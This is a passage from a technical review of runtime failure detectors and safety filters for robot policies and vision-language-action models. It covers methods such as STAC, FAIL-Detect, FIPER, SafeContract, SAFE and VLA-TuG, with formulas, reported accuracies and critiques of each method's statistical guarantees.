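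Nobody can collect a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, so they set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on familiar data, and the guarantee again covers only false alarms. The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, which might happen with the M&Ms if the encoder represents the new bag much like the old one.

Errors in the world model can make a robot less safe with a filter than without one. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared image encoders on several simulated tasks. In one task, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Without a filter, it violated this constraint for an average of 5.0 time steps per episode. With an encoder called R3M, a filter that first predicted the next latent state raised the average to 8.1, while a filter that scored the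 proposed action directly lowered it to 1.9. With the DINOv2 encoder, the predictive filter did better, averaging 1.9 compared with 3.5 for direct scoring. R3M evidently captured the information relevant to safety but gave the world model a poor basis for prediction. The paper also found that the encoders that detected failures best did not always produce the best filters, so a developer has to test the whole filter in operation.

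A robot can also check its world model as it works. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses incoming observations to estimate the model's prediction error and adjusts the safety value to compensate. This correction can begin only after at least one wrong prediction, so it should help most with persistent errors, such as a bag that stays stiffer than expected throughout a lift, and least with a single error that has already spilled the sweets.

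## Anomaly detectors that watch camera images and motor commands

An anomaly detector can learn from recordings of a robot doing its job properly what those runs have in common, and raise an alarm when a new run differs from them. It doesn't need examples of failures such as spills or broken glasses. Unlike a latent filter, it also doesn't need a world model of how objects such as bags or glasses behave.

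Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SafeContract all monitor camera images and motor commands, but they look for different signs of trouble. Their developers tested them on small, single-task policies, so the results are only indirect evidence about VLAs.

### Sentinel: agreement between successive plans

A policy that outputs action chunks usually executes only the first part of a chunk before it plans again. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used diffusion policies that planned 16 actions and executed 4 or 8 of them. The remaining 12 or 8 actions cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. If the scene develops as it did in training, the two chunks should be similar where they overlap. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, measures their disagreement with a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency).

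Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would be misleading. A policy may have learned to pass an obstacle on either side, and the random starting numbers can decide which side a given chunk takes. STAC therefore samples a batch of chunks, up to 256, at every planning step and compares whole batches. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\beta},$$

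where $a$ and $a'$ come from the earlier batch, $b$ and $b'$ from the later one, and all of them contain only the overlapping actions. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two batches have the same distribution, the terms cancel. If every earlier plan goes left and every later plan goes right, the distance is close to 2.

STAC adds up these distances from the start of the episode:

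$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D_{i,i+1},$$

where $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned by time $t$. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

A policy can also fail while its plans agree with one another, for instance by standing still. Sentinel's other component is a vision-language model, which receives about one video frame per second, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, answers them, and then outputs "ok" or "failure". When the model was GPT-4o, it took 14 seconds on average to respond, so Agia and colleagues rely on it only for failures that develop slowly. Sentinel raises an alarm if either component does.

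The two components did well on different tasks. In one simulation, two mobile arms had to close the three lids of a box, and the policy often failed erratically. STAC caught 99 per cent of these failures and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of successes. In another, the arms had to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy usually failed by smoothly letting go too early. STAC caught only 12 per cent of the failures on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a majority vote over three prompts, caught 85 per cent, and the full system caught 88 per cent with false alarms on 11 per cent of successes. Both language models date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

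In a test where a real robot had to push a chair under a table, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and GPT-4o detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successes. The threshold came from only 10 successful runs, too few for a conformal guarantee at the 5 per cent level.

Agia and colleagues also removed some successful runs from the calibration data by hand, such as those in which the robot jittered. They warn that if the robot damages the lids while closing the box and the run stays in the data, the detector will treat such damage as normal. An engineer can therefore partly account for collateral damage by removing runs that cause it, even when the task label counts them as successes. STAC will react to the damage only if it shows up in the policy's plans.

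### FAIL-Detect: the familiarity of an observation

STAC's repeated sampling is slow. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, measured 1.45 seconds per check with 256 samples on a workstation graphics card. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, can use many scores, and the one they favour, logpZO, took about 0.04 seconds. It is computed only from the observation $O$, which combines image features with the robot's joint readings.

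1. During training, it mixes each observation from the successful demonstrations with random noise $Z$, giving $O[s] = O + s(Z - O)$ for values of $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. A network $f$ learns to predict the direction from the observation to the noise, so that $f(O[s], s) \approx Z - O$.
3. At run time, the network takes one step from the new observation towards the noise, and the score is the squared length of the result:

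$$\hat Z = O + f(O,0), \qquad \text{score} = \|\hat Z\|^2.$$

Xu and colleagues interpret this as a density estimate. The log-probability of standard Gaussian noise is $-\tfrac12\|\hat Z\|^2$ plus a constant, so larger values are less probable. A familiar observation should therefore produce typical noise, and an unfamiliar one should produce improbably large values.

Because the score comes from a single step, it doesn't show how probable an observation is. If the noise is independent of the observation, the best prediction at $s=0$ is the average of $Z - O$, which is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give $\hat Z = 0$ for every familiar observation, common or rare. The score is still a reasonable novelty detector, probably because the network makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data.

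The threshold varies over the episode, since grasping a towel looks different from carrying it. At time $t$ it is

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + w\,\sigma_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that moment, $\sigma_t$ sets how the width of the band changes over time, and conformal prediction chooses $w$. At most 5 per cent of new successful runs from the same source should ever cross the threshold.

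Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two arms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. With the best FAIL-Detect score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the robots. An engineer would have to choose one score in advance and could expect somewhat lower accuracy. The logpZO score was among the three best in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, and its jumps often coincided with visible events, such as a square nut slipping from the gripper.

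The comparison also exposed a weakness in STAC's running total, which grows with the length of an episode even when the plans get no worse. On the square-nut task, successful runs lasted 151 steps on average, but STAC raised its alarms after an average of 352 steps. A time-varying threshold reduced the average alarm time to 119 steps.

### FIPER: novelty and indecision together

FIPER predicts failure only when it finds evidence in both the observations and the actions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reasoned that a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and may briefly hesitate during a successful run. They expected unfamiliar scenes and hesitation to coincide mainly when the policy was about to fail.

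FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. Another, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the remaining error,

$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t) = \|f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t)\|.$$

The network $g$ provides an arbitrary target that $f_\theta$ can match only near the observations it was trained on. Both networks take their image features from the policy's own encoder, so FIPER needs some access to the policy. The detector did much worse when Römer and colleagues used raw images instead.

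The other score, action-chunk entropy, measures indecision. At each planning step, FIPER samples $B$ chunks, between 30 and 256 in the experiments. For each future moment $i$ in the chunk, it divides the space around the planned gripper positions into cells and records the share $p_c^i$ of samples in each cell $c$. It then adds up the entropies:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_c p_c^i \log_2 p_c^i.$$

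Suppose 32 sampled plans pass an obstacle, half in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right. The entropy of their positions at that moment is 1 bit, however far apart the two groups are. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. Variance could be higher in the first case, because it increases with the distance between the groups.

STAC also has trouble with this kind of choice. If half of the earlier plans go left and all of the later ones do, its distance is about $0.5 + 1 - 2(0.5) = 0.5$, even though the policy has only committed to one direction. Römer and colleagues tested STAC and action-chunk entropy on a simulated task of pushing two blocks into matching boxes, which allows many valid orders and directions. STAC detected 9 per cent of failures, and action-chunk entropy detected 76 per cent.

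FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 92 per cent of failures and raised no alarm on 65 per cent of successes. On failed runs, the alarm came on average 30 per cent of the way to the time limit. Balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 69 for logpZO and 68 for STAC. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and type of threshold by its performance on these same tasks, so all three accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

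Requiring both signs made a large difference. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, the detector caught every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successes.

Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for two types of threshold, but the type that performed best has no such guarantee. With one of the guaranteed types, FIPER detected 72 per cent of failures and raised no alarm in 84 per cent of successful runs, and its alarms came at 47 per cent of the time limit. The proof also assumes that the novelty detector is trained on different runs from those used to set the threshold. The experiments used the same runs for both, which probably makes those runs look too familiar to the detector and the threshold too low.

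STAC's results depend heavily on how it combines its scores. Agia and colleagues reported that STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90 per cent on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Römer and colleagues got 71 per cent on recordings from the same study, using a sliding window instead of a running total. They found that running totals do best when failures last much longer than successes, so part of the original result may reflect episode length.

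Some failures give no early sign. In one real-world task, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel, and the researchers sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis beforehand. The twisted rope looked normal until the robot laid it down and it sprang back.

### SafeContract: statistics of the commands alone

SafeContract reads only the motor commands, so it is the easiest of the four to run on the output of a hosted model. Each check takes about 13 microseconds. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) used it to test which properties of the commands are associated with task failure.

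Let $a_{t,j}$ be the command to joint or axis $j$ at step $t$, and let $\Delta a_{t,j} = a_{t,j} - a_{t-1,j}$. The three main scores for an episode are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reversal rate} &= \text{share of pairs } (t,j) \text{ with } \Delta a_{t,j}\,\Delta a_{t-1,j} < 0,\\
\text{jerk} &= \sqrt{\text{mean of } (\Delta^3 a_{t,j})^2},\\
\text{speed violations} &= \text{number of pairs } (t,j) \text{ with } |\Delta a_{t,j}| > v_{\max,j}.
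\end{aligned}$$

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it uses the third difference $\Delta^3$. Gupta describes a reversal as a change in the sign of the action. But the commands in PushT are positions between 0 and 512, whose sign never changes, so Gupta must mean the sign of the movement, as in the formula.

The study covers 450 simulated episodes. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy each ran 200 episodes of PushT. VQ-BeT picks from a learned set of discrete movements. ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks, ran 50 episodes in which two arms with 14 joints in total passed a cube between them. The AUROCs come from 100 episodes for each PushT policy and all 50 ACT episodes.

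| Score | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of successive movements | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Reversals predict failure for all three policies. A robot that keeps moving back and forth beside the T-shaped block is usually not making progress, whatever kind of network controls it. The relationship is weaker for Diffusion Policy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.88.

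Jerk is a useful signal for VQ-BeT but not for Diffusion Policy. Gupta argues that switching between discrete movements causes jumps, while a diffusion policy's repeated refinement smooths them out. This is plausible for these two policies, which both performed the PushT task, where VQ-BeT's average jerk was 2.7 times Diffusion Policy's. ACT fell between the two, but this is weaker evidence because it performed a different task with seven times as many command dimensions, as Gupta acknowledges.

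Despite the paper's title, none of the three policies takes a language instruction, and the largest has 262 million parameters. None was tested on a real robot, where sensor noise and friction could change how often commands reverse.

Gupta also computed every score over a whole episode and reported no detection times. Reversals raise the score even when they come long after the decisive mistake, so an AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show that a monitor could have given an early warning.

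### Why a speed limit is still useful

Gupta's results are a good reason not to treat speed violations as a sign of task failure. With Diffusion Policy, episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, perhaps because successful runs involved larger movements.

A speed limit also protects people from injury, a benefit that an AUROC for task failure does not measure. If part of an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits someone's hand at 1 metre per second, it carries $\tfrac12 m v^2 = 2$ joules of energy. At half the speed it carries 0.5 joules, and its braking distance also falls to a quarter. The person benefits equally whether or not the robot would have gone on to deliver the plate. A fast swing close to a person's face may be part of a successful episode, so a good safety limit should respond to some motions that a good predictor of task failure should ignore.

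SafeContract can also enforce its limits by clipping commands. With clipping, the success rate fell from 58 to 57 per cent for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5 to 54.5 for VQ-BeT and from 62 to 56 for ACT. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 50 episodes per condition, the data for ACT are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

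Limiting speed also does not limit the force of a sustained push, because the controller of a blocked arm keeps applying a torque of $K_p(q^{*}-q)$, where $q^{*}$ is the target position and $q$ is the actual position. An engineer can cap this torque by limiting the gap between the two positions, which requires reading the joint encoders as well as the commands. If $K_p$ is 100 newton-metres per radian, a maximum gap of 0.1 radians limits that part of the torque to 10 newton-metres.

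### Smooth motion towards the wrong goal

These detectors can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong task. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the blue cup in the sink and it takes the green one, which it has handled many times. The images are familiar, so the novelty scores of FAIL-Detect and FIPER stay low. The policy is confident, so successive plans agree and the entropy is low. The arm moves directly to the cup, with few reversals.

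The same images and commands would be a perfect run if the instruction had been to move the green cup. A score computed only from images and commands is therefore the same for both runs, so no threshold can separate them. Sentinel did not detect the dropped cloth when it used STAC alone, which is a milder version of this problem. Gupta also accepts that no monitor that checks only commands can detect a valid movement towards the wrong target.

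Of the four systems, only Sentinel checks the robot's behaviour against the task description, using its vision-language model. The 14-second delay of this check may be acceptable when the robot has put the wrong cup in the sink, but it would be much too long if the robot had picked up cleaning fluid instead of cooking oil and begun to pour. As with AEGIS, the vision-language model might make the same mistake as the VLA. Detectors trained on a VLA's activations may do better because the activations can combine the image with the instruction.

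### Alarms at harmless novelty

False alarms are common when a policy generalises well. In the box-closing experiment, Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box beyond anything in the training data, and the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes. Three detectors that measured how much each observation resembled earlier ones raised an alarm in all of these successes. STAC raised an alarm in 7 per cent of them, because the policy's plans stayed consistent even though the box looked different.

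Xu and colleagues had similar trouble on real robots. For the spill task, they tested with a green towel instead of the white and grey ones in the training data. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. Most of their detectors performed worse after these changes when they used thresholds from the familiar setting, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Separate thresholds for each setting helped, but an engineer would then need successful runs from every new kitchen before trusting the monitor there. Some of the flagged runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that those alarms may have been justified.

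FIPER reduces false alarms by requiring two signs of failure, but 35 per cent of successful runs in its tests still triggered an alarm. If 5 per cent of runs fail and FIPER performs as it did in those tests, 1,000 runs would produce 46 correct alarms and about 330 false ones. The false alarm rate could be lower in everyday use, because Römer and colleagues deliberately altered the scene in most of their test runs.

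Novelty is likely to become a weaker sign of failure as policies improve, because VLAs are trained on varied data so that they can work in unfamiliar kitchens. Some newer detectors therefore look for uncertainty in the policy itself. The method in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to a VLA's weights and measures how much the resulting actions disagree. A new towel need not trigger an alarm if all the altered versions fold it the same way. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) looks for unusual values in the network's internal features and doesn't require repeated action samples or recordings of failures.

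## SAFE: a failure classifier trained on the policy's activations

A VLA computes its activations from the instruction as well as the images, so they may reveal that a robot told to take the blue cup is taking the green one. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on these activations to estimate whether an episode is failing. They wanted one detector that would work on many tasks, including tasks with no recorded failures.

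SAFE learns from successful and failed episodes, with one label for each episode.

### Which activations SAFE reads

Gu and colleagues used activations from the last layer before the network converts them into actions. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs discrete tokens, produce one vector per token at that layer. The original π0 uses flow matching, so it produces one vector for each future action at each refinement step, or 500 vectors for a chunk of 50 actions refined in ten steps.

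SAFE reduces all of these to a single vector $e_t$ for each inference by taking the first, the last, the average, or the first and last concatenated. Gu and colleagues tried the options for each model and kept whichever worked best on held-out episodes of the training tasks.

### From activations to a score

They tested two small networks. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network $g$ with two layers. It gives each time step a number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds these up:

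$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is roughly a count of the steps so far that resembled steps from failed episodes. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one, the training loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big],$$

which pulls the count towards its maximum in failed episodes and towards zero in successful ones. The output at step $\tau$ is part of every later total, so in an episode of $T$ steps it enters the loss $T-\tau+1$ times. The first step therefore counts $T$ times and the last step once. This favours early alarms, but early steps are also where a robot that later fails is most likely to be doing fine.

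The other network is an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step and outputs a score between 0 and 1. During training, each step gets the label of its episode, as with the first network. Either network trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each inference.

SAFE uses the same kind of time-varying conformal band as FAIL-Detect for its threshold. The band follows the average score of successful episodes. The MLP needs a time-varying threshold because its score can only rise. A constant threshold low enough to catch an early failure would eventually flag many long successes.

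### Familiar tasks and new ones

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, and SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot set-ups. They also ran π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. They kept three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, one in four SimplerEnv tasks and three of the 13 real-arm tasks out of training. The table gives the AUROC.

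| Policy and test | MLP, familiar tasks | MLP, new tasks | LSTM, familiar tasks | LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Elapsed time doesn't explain these figures. Failed episodes last longer in LIBERO, so Gu and colleagues compared all episodes of a task at the point where the shortest one ended. On the real arm, all episodes of a task had the same length.

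On new tasks in simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged 0.78 and 0.77. The best alternative reached 0.74 by measuring whether an activation vector was closer to stored vectors from failures or from successes. Much of the signal is evidently in the activations themselves, and the trained classifier adds a little. Methods that used the probabilities OpenVLA and π0-FAST assign to their own action tokens averaged only 0.54 to 0.62.

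Of these results, the 0.64 on new tasks with a real arm matters most for deployment. Plots of the activations suggest why it is so low. In LIBERO-10, π0-FAST mostly failed in the same way, by issuing unstable commands that moved the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. The activations from those failures clustered together, whatever the task. On the real arm, the activations from failures did not form a separate cluster, and Gu and colleagues suspect this is because the failures were too varied.

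To assess detection times, a person marked the moment in each failed episode when someone should have stepped in. With a false-alarm limit of 15 per cent, SAFE often raised its alarm before that moment. For π0-FAST in LIBERO-10, it flagged 40 per cent of failures just after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so those alarms must come from the scene and the instruction rather than from a mistake, perhaps because the policy tends to fail on that task. Such a forecast could help someone decide whether to let the robot start, but not when to intervene.

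The false-alarm limit itself did not carry over reliably. On new tasks, SAFE exceeded it in three of the five settings.

### A score with no cause attached

On the real arm, SAFE raised an alarm in one episode after the policy froze and in another after an object slipped out of the gripper. It output the same kind of number both times, so an operator who saw only that number would not know whether to restart the policy or pick up the object.

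SAFE's score doesn't predict a specific event, so a high value doesn't mean that a glass will fall in two seconds, or that anything will fall. A safety filter couldn't use the score to find a better action, because SAFE scores the activations behind the action chunk the policy has already chosen and has no model of what another chunk would do. An engineer can check the score only against the outcome of the episode. If a probe instead estimated a named quantity, such as the gripper's height or the share of the task completed, the engineer could compare its output with the real value at any moment.

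That outcome is task success, so SAFE's training counts an episode with a broken glass as a success if the plate arrives.

### Which moments carry the signal

A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and then drop it beside the bowl. SAFE's training labels the whole episode as a failure, including the good grasp. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this teaches the detector to confuse normal actions with bad ones. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, also has only one label per episode, but its training method tries to identify the steps that distinguish failures from successes.

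It uses an LSTM and two losses. The first compares the highest score in a failed episode $f$ with the highest score in a successful one $s$:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{s}\big).$$

With a margin $m = 1$, a failed episode that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training can reduce it by raising the failed episode's peak or lowering the successful one's. The other steps of the failed episode don't enter this loss, so the good grasp can keep a low score. The second loss takes the largest jump in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

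The second loss works poorly alone, because the largest jump means little until the first loss has shaped the scores. For π0 on LIBERO-10, balanced accuracy was about 60 per cent with only the second loss, 86 per cent with only the first and 89 per cent with both. When Park and colleagues gave every step the episode's label without changing the rest of the training, accuracy fell by about 19 points.

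On new tasks in LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 83 per cent with OpenVLA and 89 per cent with π0, compared with 78 and 80 per cent for SAFE's MLP. On a real arm running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 91 per cent on new cube tasks and 97 per cent on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80 and 88 per cent for SAFE. SAFE did slightly better on the familiar cube tasks, with 99 per cent against 97.

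Park and colleagues also report that Hide-and-Seek was more accurate than a vision-language model that watched the video, by 84 to 71 per cent, and took a thousandth of a second per check compared with 2.3 seconds. The speed difference matters, but the accuracy comparison puts the vision-language model at a disadvantage, because the whole episode was flagged if it judged even one frame a failure. A single mistake during a long successful episode therefore caused a false alarm.

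*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses motor commands as hints about when a failure occurs. A robot that keeps trying the same grasp produces action chunks that resemble one another, while one that flails produces large movements and inconsistent chunks. The size and consistency of the actions therefore serve as rough labels for individual steps. Ma, Liu and Zhu also found that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways, so rough labels that work well for one policy may work poorly for another.

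A detector can achieve high accuracy without predicting failures if it recognises them after they happen, such as when a dropped carrot is already on the table. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLA-TuG, a probe trained to predict failures from earlier steps. For each failed episode, Gemini 3.5 Flash marked when the decisive mistake became apparent, at a cost of about one cent per episode. Training labels every step up to that moment "failure" and ignores everything after it.

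VLA-TuG takes the activations from one layer of the policy's vision-language part and averages them separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction. An LSTM turns these averages into a score. Podolinsky and colleagues tested it with π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the marked mistake. They measured the average share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A monitor that raised alarms equally often in failures and successes would average at most 20 per cent. The table gives the results on new tasks.

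| Test | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 40 | 35 | 48 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 39 | 51 | 47 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 46 | 41 | 47 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 24 | 30 | 39 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 20 | 25 | 26 |

The choice of labels mattered most on entirely new skills, where labelling every step of a failed episode lowered VLA-TuG's score from 39 to 22. On the real arm, none of the three did much better than chance on an unseen task, and VLA-TuG's lead there disappeared when the researchers moved the marked failure times one second later.

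### Monitoring without recorded failures

Recording failures is expensive and sometimes breaks things. The method in *VLA-FAIL*, by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, avoids it by comparing the policy's last-layer activations with those it produces on its own fine-tuning data. For each position $j$ in the action chunk, the method stores the mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ of the activations. At run time, the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance,

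$$\max_j\; (f_j - \mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_j^{-1}(f_j - \mu_j).$$

This distance measures each activation's deviation relative to how much that activation normally varies. If activations vary independently, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance for an activation that normally varies by 0.1, but only 0.25 for one that normally varies by 1. The method always starts flow matching from the same random numbers when it computes $f_j$, because otherwise the activations would change even when the images did not.

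A second score compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks, as STAC does, but uses one chunk each time instead of a batch. It divides the disagreement by how far the chunk moves the gripper, so a one-centimetre mismatch raises the score more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. Either score can trigger the alarm. Together they add 1 to 2 per cent to inference time.

Seligmann and colleagues tested a detector that combines chunk consistency and activation distance on six real tasks, using π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a detector can catch every failure without a false alarm. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of episodes that fail. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. Combining the two scores was safer than choosing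 one in advance, but it could also do worse than the better score alone. On a kitchen task with π0.5, chunk consistency alone scored 0.99, activation distance alone scored 0.62, and the combination scored 0.74.

The method suits a robot that keeps doing the tasks in its fine-tuning data. In tests of VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, a related Mahalanobis detector, which compared distances to successes and failures, scored 71 on familiar skills and 16 on new ones. Seligmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores the instruction, so it may not catch the robot with the green cup.

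### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

SAFE's conformal threshold limits only false alarms, while VLA-TuG also tries to limit missed failures. For each candidate threshold, VLA-TuG counts the false alarms and the failures not caught in time on a calibration set. It then tests whether each count could be this low by chance, and accepts the threshold only if that is unlikely for both. If no threshold passes, the method reports that it can't meet the targets.

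The test is strict. Suppose the limit for false alarms is 15 per cent and the calibration set has 80 successes. A detector exactly at the limit would flag 12 of them on average. VLA-TuG tests at a significance level of 0.0025, and three false alarms pass while four don't:

$$P(X \le 3) \approx 0.0013, \qquad P(X \le 4) \approx 0.0047, \qquad X \sim \text{Bin}(80,\,0.15).$$

Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG's bounds held on new tasks in up to 86 per cent of runs, against at most 21 per cent for earlier methods. The comparison favours VLA-TuG because the 86 per cent excludes runs in which it found no acceptable threshold. There were 14 runs, each consisting of training and calibrating the detector once. With a false-alarm limit of 15 per cent, VLA-TuG found an acceptable threshold in seven runs, and the limit held on new tasks in six of those. The 86 per cent also covers only false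 alarms. The 21 per cent is for a simpler conformal method with a constant threshold, over all 14 runs. SAFE's time-varying band kept to the 15 per cent limit in 29 per cent of runs.

Being able to reject a threshold is still an advantage, because an engineer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. But on new tasks, the accepted thresholds caught only 27 per cent of failures in time. SAFE's band caught 33 per cent, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

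With limits on both errors, one can also calculate how trustworthy an alarm is. If a share $\pi$ of episodes fail, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, and the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.15$, the highest $\beta$ that VLA-TuG could certify in at least half of the runs was also 0.15. These cancel, so the bound equals $\pi$, and even an uninformative alarm could satisfy the guarantee. With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\beta = 0.35$, the bound is 71 per cent on the test data, where more than half of the episodes failed, but only about 8 per cent for a robot that fails in 5 per cent of episodes.

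### Naming the type of failure

SAFE's score does not indicate why a robot is failing. VLA-TuG partly addresses this with another output that sorts failures into ten types, such as a missed grasp, the wrong object, or an object knocked over. On LIBERO-X, Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarer types to leave seven, so a random guess would be right 14 per cent of the time. With each type weighted equally, VLA-TuG was right 34 to 36 per cent of the time on familiar tasks and 20 to 26 per cent on new ones. The three types it rated most likely included the right one in 56 to 60 per cent of failures on new tasks, compared with 43 per cent for three random guesses.

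On the real arm, the classifier identified the failure type correctly in 54 per cent of failures on familiar tasks and 22 per cent on new ones, where random guessing would get 20 per cent. A practitioner could use its three most likely types to decide between a retry and a full stop, but on an unfamiliar task these predictions would often be wrong. The types also apply only to failed episodes, so they don't cover damage done during a successful one.

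### Do the activations "know" about failure?

Gu and colleagues write that VLAs have high-level knowledge about success and failure. A high AUROC is weaker evidence for this claim than it appears, because a classifier can score well by detecting something that merely correlates with failure.

One such thing is the task. Suppose a policy fails in 90 per cent of episodes on one task and 10 per cent on another, with equally many episodes of each. A detector that recognises only the task gives the first task's episodes the higher score. A random failure then outranks a random success with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and they tie with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$, although the detector can't distinguish failures from successes within either task. This could explain SAFE's alarms after a single time step.

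In the experiment on the real arm, SAFE could not have scored 0.87 on familiar tasks by recognizing which tasks fail more often, because each task had equally many successes and failures. The score must reflect some difference between episodes of the same task, but that difference could be something simple, such as an object starting in a place where the policy often fails.

Mahato and Ren (2026) examined this problem in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using a linear probe, which is simpler than SAFE's networks. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 100 episodes in all, and then again with a black rectangle over part of the camera image. The success rate fell from 57 to 17 per cent. They recorded activations from three of the network's 32 blocks and trained the probe to identify the steps shortly before a failure.

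On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe's best AUROC was 0.972. This AUROC compares steps within failed episodes, so it is not comparable with SAFE's, which compares whole episodes. A baseline that measured how much OpenVLA's actions changed when the image was altered slightly got 0.496, no better than chance.

The training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test nearly repeated episodes the probe had been trained on. The probe could have learned what each of those scenes looks like shortly before a failure, which wouldn't help in a new scene. Detecting the rectangle can't by itself explain the result, because the rectangle was present throughout each of these episodes and so doesn't indicate which step comes before the failure.

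Mahato and Ren then applied the same probe, without retraining, to episodes in which the camera image shifted. The AUROC fell to 0.689. The probe had evidently learned something beyond the one disturbance in its training data, but that might be general image quality or how far the episode had progressed. The starting positions were again the same, so 0.689 may be too optimistic for a new scene. They also tried a change in colour, but OpenVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes, so there were no failures to detect.

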